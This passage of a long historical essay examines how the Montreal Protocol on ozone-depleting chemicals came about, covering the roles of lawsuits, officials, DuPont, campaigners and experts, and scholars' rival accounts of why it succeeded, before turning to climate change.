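Few other governments went as far. Sweden chose to phase out CFC sprays from 1979, Canada obtained voluntary cuts, and the Netherlands required a label. The European Community, then the world's largest producer and exporter of CFCs, waited until 1980 and settled for a 30% cut in aerosol use from the 1976 level. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student paper that draws on the memoirs of the American negotiator Richard Benedick, notes that this left European firms free to use the cheap chemicals while American firms paid for substitutes.

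The partial measures still calmed the public. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, pointed out in a position statement that world output stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. The growing uses were refrigeration, foam and solvents, where shoppers could neither see CFCs nor refuse them. Doniger says that public interest was waning by the time NRDC returned to the issue, and that the group had to work without it.

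In its last days, the Carter administration issued a finding that the remaining uses of CFCs threatened the ozone layer. Under the Clean Air Act, such a finding obliged the EPA to regulate, and citizens' groups could sue the agency if it failed to do so. NRDC waited to sue because Ronald Reagan's first EPA head, Anne Gorsuch, might have responded by withdrawing the finding. She resigned in 1983, and NRDC sued after William Ruckelshaus, whom it trusted to respect the science, replaced her.

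Soon after NRDC filed the suit, Doniger got a call from John Hoffman, an EPA official he had never met. Hoffman told him that NRDC would win in court but get the wrong answer, because the agency had not yet built a case about alternatives and effects. He asked for two years, which NRDC gave him in a settlement, and he used the time to hold workshops with industry and campaigners. At one of them, by Doniger's account, DuPont's representatives went through the possible substitutes and explained that each would work but cost more than CFCs. Doniger asked whether the substitutes would become competitive if a limit on supply raised the price of CFCs. He is still unsure whether DuPont had set him up to ask.

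Crowds played no part in the ozone case, and the wider public played very little. A professional campaign group and a civil servant kept the issue alive and together produced a deadline. If the environmental movement contributed, it did so earlier. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, the year some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, and the right to sue under the Act lasted longer than that year's enthusiasm. Campaigners might take some comfort from this, since a short-lived constituency can leave behind a law that a few lawyers can use later.

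Diplomacy produced much less. The Vienna Convention, which governments signed in March 1985, committed them to research and the exchange of information but put no limit on any chemical. The Americans, Canadians and Nordic countries had wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which they had largely adopted already. The European Community had offered a cap on production capacity, which would have restricted its members little because their factories had capacity to spare. The convention was also slow to take effect. When a member of the British Parliament asked in March 1987 what the government was doing to comply, the minister William Waldegrave replied that it was not yet in force, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1987).

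### The ozone hole

Two months after the signing in Vienna, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station had been falling steeply every southern spring. They had seen strange readings for several years and had waited another season to make sure. NASA then rechecked its satellite records and found the same loss, which had begun in the late 1970s and was growing. Rowland, who according to Grundmann coined the name "ozone hole", now called for a ban on all uses of CFCs.

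The ozone hole was an unusual focusing event. It lay over Antarctica, which has no permanent residents, opened for only a few weeks a year, and could not be seen without instruments. Unlike West Germany's thinning trees, it reached people only through scientists and the satellite maps that newspapers printed. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes a world "struck with fear", which is too strong for some of the countries that mattered. Grundmann counted only two reports on the subject in the German press during the weeks before the Montreal Protocol, against eight in the New York Times alone. The count is crude and covers a short period, but it is hard to reconcile with general alarm.

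Scientists also had no commonly accepted explanation for the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Rowland and Molina's mechanism did not predict anything so large or so sudden, and some researchers thought unusual weather might have caused it. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology, lists the Antarctic expedition's findings, which blamed chlorine chemicals, just before its entry for November 1987, when a scientific conference confirmed them. Governments therefore agreed to binding cuts while the most frightening evidence was still open to dispute. In that respect the case resembles West Germany's in 1983, except that the alarm over ozone proved correct.

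The ordinary, less frightening evidence was better organized than ever before. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, had noticed in the early 1980s that six bodies, including NASA, the European Community and the British government, had each commissioned a separate report on ozone. He told Grundmann that industry paid more attention to the differences between the reports than to what they had in common. Watson persuaded the researchers to write a single scientific assessment, which appeared in 1986, and the United Nations later built its climate panel on the same model. By 1986 something close to Haas's epistemic community existed, with an agreed account of the cause and government officials, such as Hoffman, who shared it. Grundmann accepts that governments used the assessments to justify controls but doubts that the assessments drove the decision. Scholars have disagreed ever since about how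 far he is right.

### Washington argues with itself

By 1986 American industry had shifted its position a little. At an EPA conference that year, Doniger recalls, the industry's speaker accepted that growth in CFC production should be limited. Doniger spoke next and proposed a complete phase-out over ten years. Lee Thomas, who had succeeded Ruckelshaus at the EPA, chose a 95% cut over ten years as the American position and won over George Shultz, the secretary of state. According to Doniger, they got it through largely because the other departments were not paying attention.

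They began to pay attention once the talks were under way and the companies had complained. Benedick's later history credits American leadership for the treaty, but documents published with the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show how close that leadership came to failing. In April 1987 the State Department drafted talking points for calls to the budget office, the Commerce and Interior Departments and a White House policy office, because several agencies were questioning a position they had already approved. On 12 May, after three rounds of international negotiation, *Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations*, by the White House official Ralph Bledsoe (1987), still listed the American position as the issue to be decided. A cabinet-level council met on 20 May and settled nothing. In *Ozone Negotiations*, Negroponte (1987) then advised Shultz to write to the council's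 chairman, Attorney General Edwin Meese, and offer to take the matter to the president.

Around this time an EPA source told Doniger that Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, was arguing for a "personal protection policy" of hats and sunglasses instead of a treaty. Doniger called reporters at the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. They would not print the story on his word alone, so he suggested they ask the Interior Department, which confirmed it. He also gave them his own quick estimate that hats, sunscreen and sunglasses for everybody would cost $10 billion, compared with the industry's estimate of $1 billion for phasing down CFCs.

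One official, one lawyer and two reporters made Hodel look ridiculous without the help of a mass movement. But ridicule works on a politician only if he thinks readers care. Millions of Americans had given up their spray cans a decade earlier and knew what the ozone layer did. They had no organisation of their own, but their presence as an audience seems to have been enough to make his policy of hats and sunglasses impossible to defend in public.

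The lawsuit counted for more inside the cabinet. Doniger was told that Meese favoured a treaty because NRDC would otherwise win in court and force severe restrictions on American companies alone, which would help their European and Japanese rivals. Doniger has an interest in believing that his suit mattered, but his account fits a confidential letter to Meese in which the State Department (1987) argued that only a protocol with significant cuts could avert "needless criticism" of the administration and "probable unilateral domestic controls". The department added that a protocol would give industry a reason to look for alternatives. Public opinion was therefore part of the officials' calculation, but the only concrete threat they named was domestic regulation.

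The dispute lasted into June. On the 9th, Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, was still briefing his superiors about "deep agency divisions". Reagan, who had been treated for skin cancer, then sided with Shultz. Some historians think the cancer influenced him, but Doniger does not know whether it did.

### London asks Washington to restrain its citizens

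The other obstacle was Europe. At the end of a 30-nation conference in Vienna in February 1987, Benedick publicly accused some European governments and companies of trying to delay effective measures (Kamm, 1987, *U.S. Blames Europe for Lack of Ozone-Protection Accord*, New York Times). Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, thought at the time that a cut of 10 to 20% was the most anybody could achieve in the next decade.

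The American government ran something like a campaign of its own to rouse the citizens of other countries. It used its embassies and sent scientists abroad to explain the case for controls. Lang wrote later that the American delegation kept in constant touch with the media to create public expectations that would push reluctant delegations, mainly European ones, towards substantial cuts.

NRDC did the same in Europe and Japan, where local environmental groups had been largely passive on ozone. Benedick writes that the American campaigners' work in Britain began to show results in early 1987, with television interviews, press articles and parliamentary questions about the government's negative policy. In April the British government asked the State Department to restrain the campaigners. Hansard for that spring contains several such parliamentary questions, though it does not show who prompted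 them. According to Hansard for 30 March, the trade minister Giles Shaw was asked what information the government had used to estimate Britain's contribution to ozone depletion, and he answered that depletion was a global problem which "cannot be attributed to individual countries".

London's complaint shows that a handful of professionals could embarrass a government through television and Parliament in a country with almost no movement on the issue, but it does not show that they changed its policy. Britain kept resisting deep cuts through the spring, and Lang left open whether the European Community finally gave way to outside publicity or to its own second thoughts about the danger. Hansard records that by October a British minister was telling Parliament that his country had "played a full part" in negotiating a major environmental agreement.

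### What the Montreal Protocol required

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries promised to hold their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers, from 1992. The 50% figure, like the 30% in the sulphur protocol, came from bargaining. The Americans had first proposed a 95% cut and the Europeans something near a freeze, and no assessment had identified half as a safe level. Doniger's first reaction was that a 50% cut would not be enough.

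The Montreal Protocol's rules were much more cleverly designed than its numerical target. The protocol limits a country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 consumes 70. A separate limit covers production, with a small allowance for supplying poorer countries. Both limits apply to totals that weight each gas by how much ozone it destroys, so a country can choose which uses to give up first.

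This would have left a loophole, since factories could move to states outside the treaty and export cheap CFCs back to members. The trade measures addressed this by requiring members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Later steps covered goods that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and required members to consider extending the ban to goods made with them, such as electronics. From 1993, a member could also no longer subtract its exports to non-members when it calculated its consumption. If the 50 tonnes in the example went to a country outside the treaty, the exporter's consumption would rise from 70 tonnes to 120. Members therefore had a reason to stop selling to outsiders, which gave outsiders a reason to join before they lost their supply.

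PauseAI expects political will in the major powers to make staying out of a pause unattractive. In Montreal, lawyers and diplomats used a clause in the protocol to do this. They could do so only because the signatories already accounted for most of the world's production. To protect this advantage, the protocol would not take effect until at least 11 states representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. American firms also wanted equal treatment. A report by the Pacific Northwest Laboratory for the US Department of Energy described the aim as protecting the ozone layer as much as possible without putting American industry at a disadvantage in world markets.

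Countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. The rules for revision mattered most in the long run. From 1990 the members had to review the limits at least every four years, using new scientific, technical and economic assessments. They could then tighten the cuts on chemicals already in the treaty by a qualified majority vote, which bound every member without another round of ratification. Only adding new chemicals needed a formal amendment. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) calls this approach "start and strengthen". It describes expert panels that drew members from industry, campaign groups and universities and reported to the member states without political editing. Some of these writers ran parts of the system, and they are proud of their work and not neutral about it. But the design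 did solve a problem that defeated many other framework agreements, because experts' findings could change a binding limit without a new political battle in each capital.

The United States ratified the protocol easily. Reagan called it "a monumental achievement of science and diplomacy", as Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee, and the Senate approved it unanimously in March 1988.

### DuPont gives way, 1988

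In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. The company had promised in 1975 to do so if the chemicals proved a threat to health. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. In a letter quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile study by the campaign group Greenpeace, he stood by the 1975 promise but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

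About ten days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists led by Watson, published a new analysis of ground and satellite measurements. The analysis found that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived, had already fallen by between 1.7% and 3%. Three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

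The order of events is unusually clear. The senators' demand, the treaty and the campaigners were all already present on 4 March. The new element was an expert finding that bore directly on the condition the company had set for itself. This is good evidence for Haas's view that a new account of the danger can change an opponent's position, though here the opponent was a firm and the treaty already existed.

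DuPont also had a commercial reason to be persuaded. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFC production was becoming less profitable, while international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers new and more lucrative markets. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market at 2.7 billion dollars a year and described DuPont as the leader in the search for substitutes, with Japanese rivals close behind. The panel's report probably explains why DuPont acted in March 1988, but the company probably acted at all because of its commercial position. Without that position, Heckert could have gone on asking for more evidence for years.

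Other companies followed. In April, 15 makers and users of foam food packaging, under growing pressure, agreed to drop the most harmful CFCs by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. DuPont had given no date. Fast-food customers could see the foam boxes, as they had once seen spray cans, which may be why this industry moved so fast. Companies whose use of CFCs was hidden from customers were less keen. In August, some of them told The Christian Science Monitor that equipment already in service would be left "high and dry" if production stopped by 2000 (*Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*).

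The British move against CFC sprays came more than a decade after the American one and was better organised. Friends of the Earth published lists of CFC-free sprays and prepared a boycott of the leading brands. Early in 1988 the largest British toiletry companies announced that they would drop CFCs by the end of 1989. Margaret Thatcher, a chemist by training, took up the ozone issue that autumn, and her government held an international conference on it in London in March 1989. This was the closest the ozone case came to an organised popular campaign with a demand. It may have made the change of policy easier for Thatcher, although Britain's main CFC producer was also investing in substitutes by then. But the campaign aimed to change what shoppers bought, and it came after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, when politicians needed very little persuading.

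### London and Copenhagen, 1990 to 1992

In September 1988, before the protocol had taken effect, Thomas said for the first time that the world would have to go further. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that he cited the Ozone Trends Panel. NRDC sued the EPA again, arguing that a 50% cut was not enough. Doniger thinks the suit gave the government a reason, as before, to prefer a global solution to a domestic one. Hoffman had told him after Montreal that negotiators would be back within three years to agree to a full phase-out. They agreed to one in London in June 1990, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the dates forward again. The limits for industrial countries changed as follows.

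| | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Half the 1986 level from 1998 | None from 2000 | None from 1996 |
| Halons | 1986 level from 1992 | None from 2000 | None from 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and raw material | No limit | None from 2000 | None from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | No limit | None from 2005 | None from 1996 |
| HCFCs, the milder substitutes for CFCs | No limit | No limit | Cap from 1996, none from 2030 |
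| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | No limit | No limit | 1991 level from 1995 |

(Small exceptions for essential uses applied to several of these.)

The London meeting also had to deal with China and India, which had stayed out of the protocol and planned for large numbers of refrigerators. Neither country had a sizeable public campaign on ozone, and scientific advice had not changed their position. They wanted money, so the industrial countries set up a fund, worth at least 160 million dollars over its first three years, to pay for the change to other chemicals. Both countries joined the protocol soon afterwards, and the trade measures gave them a further reason to do so. Voters and scientists in the rich countries contributed only indirectly, by making their governments willing to pay.

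By 1991 DuPont, the leading producer, was moving faster than the treaty required. In October the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, and DuPont responded by moving its phase-out deadlines up to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). Thirteen months later the Copenhagen meeting adopted the same dates. Producers that had substitutes to sell no longer had much reason to resist, since the treaty shut out competitors who kept selling the old product. Experts supplied each new reason to tighten the limits, and the parties could act on it without waiting for public alarm to grow.

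The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. But Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from chemical manufacturing, where the Montreal Protocol exempts substances used as raw materials, are delaying the recovery.

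## How scholars have divided the credit since 1992

Political scientists began to argue about who deserved credit for the Montreal Protocol while negotiators were still tightening it. Peter Haas credited experts, and Karen Litfin credited the people who presented uncertain findings to governments. Reiner Grundmann credited a public alliance of scientists, officials and campaigners, and Robert Falkner credited the companies that made and used CFCs. They mostly agree on the events but disagree about which of these groups the treaty could have done without.

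### Experts inside the agencies

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), published in the same journal issue as his definition of an epistemic community, Haas argued that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence on ozone, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. He drew on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) is based. The scientists and officials used methods that ranged from persuading individuals to taking control of the channels through which decisions passed. Haas considered their influence on the American government and DuPont the most important, because it changed the situation in which every other government and firm had to decide. On this account, the change in the American and DuPont positions was enough to move Britain,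 even if the science did not convince it.

If Haas is right, governments should move early where members of the network hold senior posts. The United States and Britain fit this well. In Washington, members of the network were running the policy. Haas also counted Joe Farman, whose team discovered the ozone hole for a British institute, as a member, but Farman ran a research department, and the British government went on resisting.

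A meeting at Würzburg in April 1987 also supports Haas's theory. European governments had objected that their models did not give the same results as the American ones, and Soviet scientists denied that human activity affected the ozone layer at all. Leading modellers met on UNEP's behalf, ran their models under conditions as similar as they could manage, and got very similar results. Grundmann (1999) rejects Haas's theory in *Transnationale Umweltpolitik zum Schutz der Ozonschicht*, but one of the modellers he interviewed said the meeting played a key role in preparing the protocol.

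The network's membership is harder to establish. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people Haas counted, lists the scientists Sherwood Rowland, Mario Molina and Robert Watson alongside the American diplomats Richard Benedick and John Negroponte. The French version, *La communauté épistémique pour la protection de la couche d’ozone*, also lists Lee Thomas of the EPA and Mostafa Tolba, the microbiologist who ran UNEP. If Thomas, Benedick and Negroponte are counted as members, the claim that the network won over the American government is nearly the same as the claim that officials who wanted a treaty beat those who did not. They did win, and their victory mattered, but it does not show whether the evidence made them want a treaty.

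Grundmann doubts that an epistemic community existed before the joint assessment of 1986, but his main objection is that the experts had no consensus to pass on even afterwards. When governments signed the protocol, scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole and had no agreed figure for the long-term trend in ozone worldwide. Most of them believed by about 1986 that CFC emissions had to fall drastically, but Grundmann attributes this to shock at the hole, which surprised them as much as everybody else.

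Haas had partly answered this objection in advance. In 1992 he quoted a member of the network who was willing to accept the "plausibility of a causal link without certainty", and a year later he wrote that the members' environmental values led them to recommend action despite gaps in the evidence. Grundmann replies that this undoes the definition, because Haas's test requires members to withdraw when new findings shake their causal beliefs, and people who act on their values despite such gaps are unlikely to do so.

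The early 1980s provided a weak test of this. Forecasts of long-term ozone loss shrank so much that chemical companies around the world stopped looking for substitutes, yet Rowland and his allies kept to the demand they had made in 1974. The test is weak because the chemistry behind the forecasts still stood, but it suggests that the best-known ozone scientists behaved more like campaigners than Haas's scheme allows.

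Haas has since restated his view without addressing this criticism. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, published by GESDA, a Geneva organisation concerned with science and diplomacy, he says that experts appointed by governments tend to give the advice policymakers want, whereas members of an epistemic community are already involved in both policy and science. He says the bottom line on today's larger environmental problems is "the political will to change things", which is close to what his theory set out to explain.

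### Acting without proof

Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, focuses less on who the experts were than on how people used incomplete knowledge. Her central figures are "knowledge brokers", intermediaries who interpreted the science for policymakers. She describes them as a small group without the usual political or economic resources, who offered a multigenerational view alongside the policymakers' short-term one. According to India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of the book, she considers the epistemic community approach incomplete and thinks the power of competing bodies of knowledge was decisive.

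If she is right, governments can agree on limits before scientists agree on causes, provided that the case for caution has prevailed. The protocol's timing supports her. Canan and colleagues accept that the proof was not conclusive at the time and say the negotiators relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that states should act against a serious danger before the science is certain.

Grundmann's interviews show that advocates of a treaty officially justified it by the models' long-term forecasts and left out the ozone hole, because it might still turn out to have a natural cause, but unofficially used the hole wherever they could. About ten days before the Montreal conference, New Scientist quoted Watson as saying that ozone had already fallen by about 3% worldwide, almost certainly because of CFCs. In Montreal, Watson then showed pictures of the hole, although the negotiators had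 decided not to use that information. One participant compared this to a judge ordering a jury to ignore a remark: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain."

This arrangement protected the treaty whatever had caused the ozone hole. The official case for cutting CFCs would still have stood if the cause was natural, and the parties could tighten the limits if it was CFCs. Nearly everyone Grundmann interviewed thought the hole had been decisive in reaching the compromise.

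Grundmann comes closer to Litfin than to Haas, but he gives scientists a much more active part than Litfin does, since she writes that they rarely recommended policies. He also disagrees with her description of precaution as gradually rising from a marginal idea to the dominant one. He thinks it prevailed in the United States from the start, suffered a setback around 1980 and then recovered. The 1978 spray-can ban supports his view of precaution, since American regulators acted on models before anybody had measured a loss of ozone due to CFCs.

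A broader problem with Litfin's approach is that it is hard to disprove. Once the outcome is known, a historian can always find a winning framing to explain a treaty or a losing one to explain a failure. Such an explanation needs evidence of the winning framing from before the decision, so the early American preference for caution supports it better than anything negotiators said afterwards.

### A network that worked in public

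Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that two rival networks fought over CFCs for more than a decade, and that one won mainly by taking allies from the other. The winning side included outspoken scientists, EPA and State Department officials, UNEP and NRDC lawyers. If Grundmann is right, a country is likely to regulate when it has scientists who campaign in public, active environmental groups and an attentive press, even if its researchers know no more than those in other countries.

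His comparison of the United States with West Germany is the best evidence for this.

| | United States, 1974 | West Germany, 1974 | United States, 1987 | West Germany, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active environmental groups | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research groups working on the problem | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scientists speaking out in public | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong press attention | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
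| Industry in favour of regulation | No | No | Yes | No |

Scientists in the United States and West Germany accepted the same main findings, which came from America in the 1970s. The United States banned most CFC sprays, while West Germany settled for an informal understanding with its industry. By 1987 West Germany also had scientists speaking publicly, campaigners and press coverage, and it wanted strict international limits. This is the closest thing in the ozone record to a test of how domestic pressure affects policy when the scientific advice is the same. It also counts against explanations based on industry alone, because Hoechst, the main West German producer, still opposed controls when the government changed its position.

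The comparison covers only two countries, and four of the conditions changed together, so nobody can tell from it whether the scientists, the campaigners or the newspapers made the difference. The two cases were not independent either. Grundmann himself stresses that scientists, campaigners and journalists influenced one another across the Atlantic.

His count of press articles in the weeks before Montreal, eight in the New York Times against two in the German press, is much weaker evidence. He concludes that the American media had raised much higher expectations than the European media had. He may be right, but the articles appeared after Washington had settled its position in June, so they cannot have caused it. Despite the sparse coverage there, West Germany was already one of the European governments closest to the American position, and its delegate had been saying so to reporters since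 February. The count also leaves out Britain, the government that most needed persuading.

Something other than ozone coverage must therefore have moved the government in Bonn. Grundmann thinks domestic politics mattered most. The governing coalition had taken up green themes at home and then wanted to lead abroad, and one of his interviewees remembered British newspapers remarking that the Germans were obviously under pressure from their Greens. After the alarm over dying forests, voters who cared about the environment in general and a party that could win their votes may have done more to protect the ozone layer than any news about ozone. This evidence somewhat supports the weak form of the claim about movements, although it rests largely on what participants recalled several years later.

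Grundmann gives little credit to organised protest. Apart from NRDC, he writes, environmental groups got involved on a significant scale only after the world was already alarmed, and their intervention was not a key event. In his account, the public consists mostly of newspaper readers, whom a fairly small number of scientists and officials knew how to reach.

Grundmann's view of the public's role has also changed. In 2002 he wrote that a strong, publicly visible network had alarmed the world and decided the controversy, and he made fun of people who called the ozone problem simple because somebody had solved it. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, calls ozone a "tame" problem, one with a single clear solution, and says that the discussion took place "at a relatively low level of public involvement". By then he had already criticised the United Nations climate panel for copying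 the ozone model, and he mainly wanted to show that it is a bad model for climate policy. The later description fits the events of 1985 to 1987 better. It also brings him closer to the scholars who explain the treaty by cheap substitutes and a small number of producers, since he notes that five chemical firms in four countries dominated world output.

### Companies and their substitutes

The crudest economic explanation is that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes and backed a treaty in order to sell them. Benedick denied this, writing that events after Montreal proved there had been "no secret substitutes on the shelf". Maxwell and Briscoe, who stress the falling profits from CFCs, say only that the industry had already identified promising alternatives and that DuPont's contacts with officials put it in a good position to exploit the negotiations. Adil Najam of Boston University, in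 the article for which GESDA interviewed Haas, adds that the established producers were beginning to feel competition from countries such as Mexico, India and China, and expected a limit to hurt those rivals more.

Profit alone cannot explain why the producers stopped their research on substitutes in 1980 and resumed it in 1986, or why DuPont moved before its European competitors. Grundmann attributes both to the threat of regulation at home. NRDC's lawsuit had given the EPA a deadline, and a Senate bill proposed American cuts together with trade restrictions on countries that did not follow. Grundmann suspects that DuPont also feared lawsuits from people with skin cancer, after an EPA study in 1986 forecast 40 million extra cases over 88 years. A manager in DuPont's CFC division said that it could not "let the whole company get a bad name" because of those chemicals.

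Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* gives figures that help reconcile the two sides. DuPont spent about 70 million dollars on substitutes in the late 1970s, restarted the programme in 1986, and spent more than 30 million in 1988 and 45 million in 1989, so it had a head start in research but no finished product. The prospect of new markets probably made DuPont willing to give up CFCs, and the threat of American regulation explains why it changed its position when it did.

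Falkner writes mostly about the years after 1987. He argues that companies had "technological power" because governments never seriously considered doing the research themselves and had to rely on industry to tell them what was feasible. If he is right, CFC use should have fallen fastest in industries that could replace the chemicals easily or had no ties to the companies that made them, even though every industry faced the same evidence and treaty.

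In 1987 chemical firms thought CFC-113, the solvent electronics makers used to clean circuit boards, would be one of the hardest to replace. But the solvent was a tiny part of the cost of an electronic product, and electronics makers did not depend on the chemical industry. In 1988 AT&T and a small company called Petroferm announced a cleaning agent made from a natural product, and other manufacturers changed their process so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners, by contrast, worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

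Campaigners affected the companies, though less than they might have hoped. Greenpeace activists climbed cranes at Hoechst's Frankfurt plant in the summer of 1989, several months after the company announced that it would stop making CFCs by 1995. CFCs brought in only about 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover, so it had little reason to put up with bad publicity. Greenpeace had more effect when it offered a product. In 1992 it persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead of the chemical industry's preferred substitutes. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators, although American safety rules helped keep them out of the United States.

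Falkner concedes to Haas that DuPont's managers later cited the growing scientific evidence as the reason for their 1988 promise to phase out CFCs. But most of the industries that used CFCs had access to the same evidence and continued to defend the limits agreed in Montreal, so evidence alone was not enough. Falkner's own explanation is also incomplete. The electronics industry insisted that it could not do without CFC-113 until a treaty threatened the supply, and substitutes that nobody was looking for in 1985 cannot explain why governments signed in 1987.

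### What comparisons of many treaties add

These accounts concern a single, famously successful treaty. Other researchers have compared many treaties. In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues (2001) studied 14 regimes, or sets of international rules, most of them environmental, and asked whether success depended on the kind of problem or on the capacity to solve it. They defined capacity as institutions, the distribution of power among states, and the skill and energy that people, including expert networks, put into reaching an agreement. They rated the ozone treaties as effective, the convention on acid rain as mixed and the Mediterranean Action Plan, an agreement against sea pollution, as ineffective. Overall, the regimes did better than the researchers' model predicted.

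The Mediterranean result is awkward for Haas, who had earlier used that sea to showcase expert networks. He still told GESDA that the Mediterranean agreement "worked pretty well", because the pollution load has stayed about constant while population and industry along the coast have grown. The disagreement is largely about whether to compare pollution today with what would have happened otherwise or with a clean sea. Holding it steady is a success only by the first standard. With only 14 cases, a few judgements of this kind can change the overall result.

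Research on ratification deals more directly with campaigners. Timmons Roberts, Bradley Parks and Alexis Vásquez (2004), in *Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why?*, compared 192 countries' participation in 22 environmental treaties. Membership of international environmental organisations did not help explain which countries took part. The best predictor was the narrowness of a country's range of exports, a sign of a weak position in the world economy. This narrowness accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in participation.

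Thomas Bernauer, Tobias Böhmelt and Vally Koubi (2013), in *Is There a Democracy–Civil Society Paradox in Global Environmental Governance?*, did find that environmental groups made ratification more likely, but the effect was smaller in more democratic countries. If campaigners worked through politicians' fear of losing elections, the effect should be larger there. Perhaps democratic governments already respond to voters, so organised groups have less to add. Both studies measure the presence of organisations rather than how hard they pressed, and neither distinguishes a mass movement from an organisation staffed by lawyers. Ratification is also a poor measure of success, since a state can easily ratify a treaty that requires nothing of it.

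The largest comparison concerns what treaties achieve once they exist. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, collected 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 strongest. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. In the other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed likely to improve the results.

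This fits the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that includes trade restrictions. It also means that a campaign or a network of experts can win a treaty and still change very little. The estimates need some care because countries that were going to cut their emissions anyway are more likely to sign, as was the case for many signatories of the first sulphur protocol. No statistical method removes that problem completely. Hoffman and colleagues also did not sort treaties by who had campaigned for them, so their results cannot show whether experts or movements deserve more credit.

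### Radiation limits without a treaty

Radiation protection is the strongest example of expert authority, and it did not need a treaty. In 1928 a congress of radiologists in Stockholm set up a small international committee on the dangers of X-rays and radium. It became the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a private body of specialists who recommend how much radiation workers, patients and the public should receive. Governments do not have to follow its advice, but almost all base their rules on it.

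The commission's recommendations become binding when governments copy them into law. In 1990 it lowered its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts (the standard unit of radiation dose) a year to an average of 20. The European Union made the lower limit compulsory for its members, while the United States kept 50 for more than three decades. The experts therefore had great influence on the new limit but could not make a large state adopt it if that state preferred the old one.

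Other professional bodies challenged the radiation experts' conclusions, and public pressure, including fear of fallout from bomb tests in the 1950s, helped shape the standards. The experts also had an easier task than people who want to restrain an industry or an army. Hospitals and laboratories could go on using radiation as long as they used it more carefully, and many of the people who had to follow the rules belonged to the professions that wrote them. The commission limited workers' doses, but governments went on testing nuclear weapons.

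The model has been hard to extend to other dangers. Tolba, who as head of UNEP helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, proposed that the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation widen its work beyond radiation. Only 8 of the committee's 21 national representatives supported the idea.

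## Climate change, 1985 to 2026

Mostafa Tolba never managed to widen the work of the radiation committee, but in 1988 the agency he ran helped to found a much larger expert body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC has since completed six rounds of reports on global warming. Thirty years after it was founded, climate protests grew into one of the largest protest movements in history. Climate change is therefore the best available test of both experts and mass movements. Emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels still rose by about three-quarters between 1990 and 2024.

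### Villach and a hot summer

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas traps heat in the atmosphere. Scientists had studied the effect since the nineteenth century and measured the gas continuously since 1958, but for years their joint assessments were mostly American. In October 1985 researchers from 29 countries met in the Austrian town of Villach. They concluded that in the first half of the twenty-first century the world could warm more than it ever had in human history, and they urged governments to start considering policies, including a convention. Grundmann dates the international assessment of climate change from this meeting.

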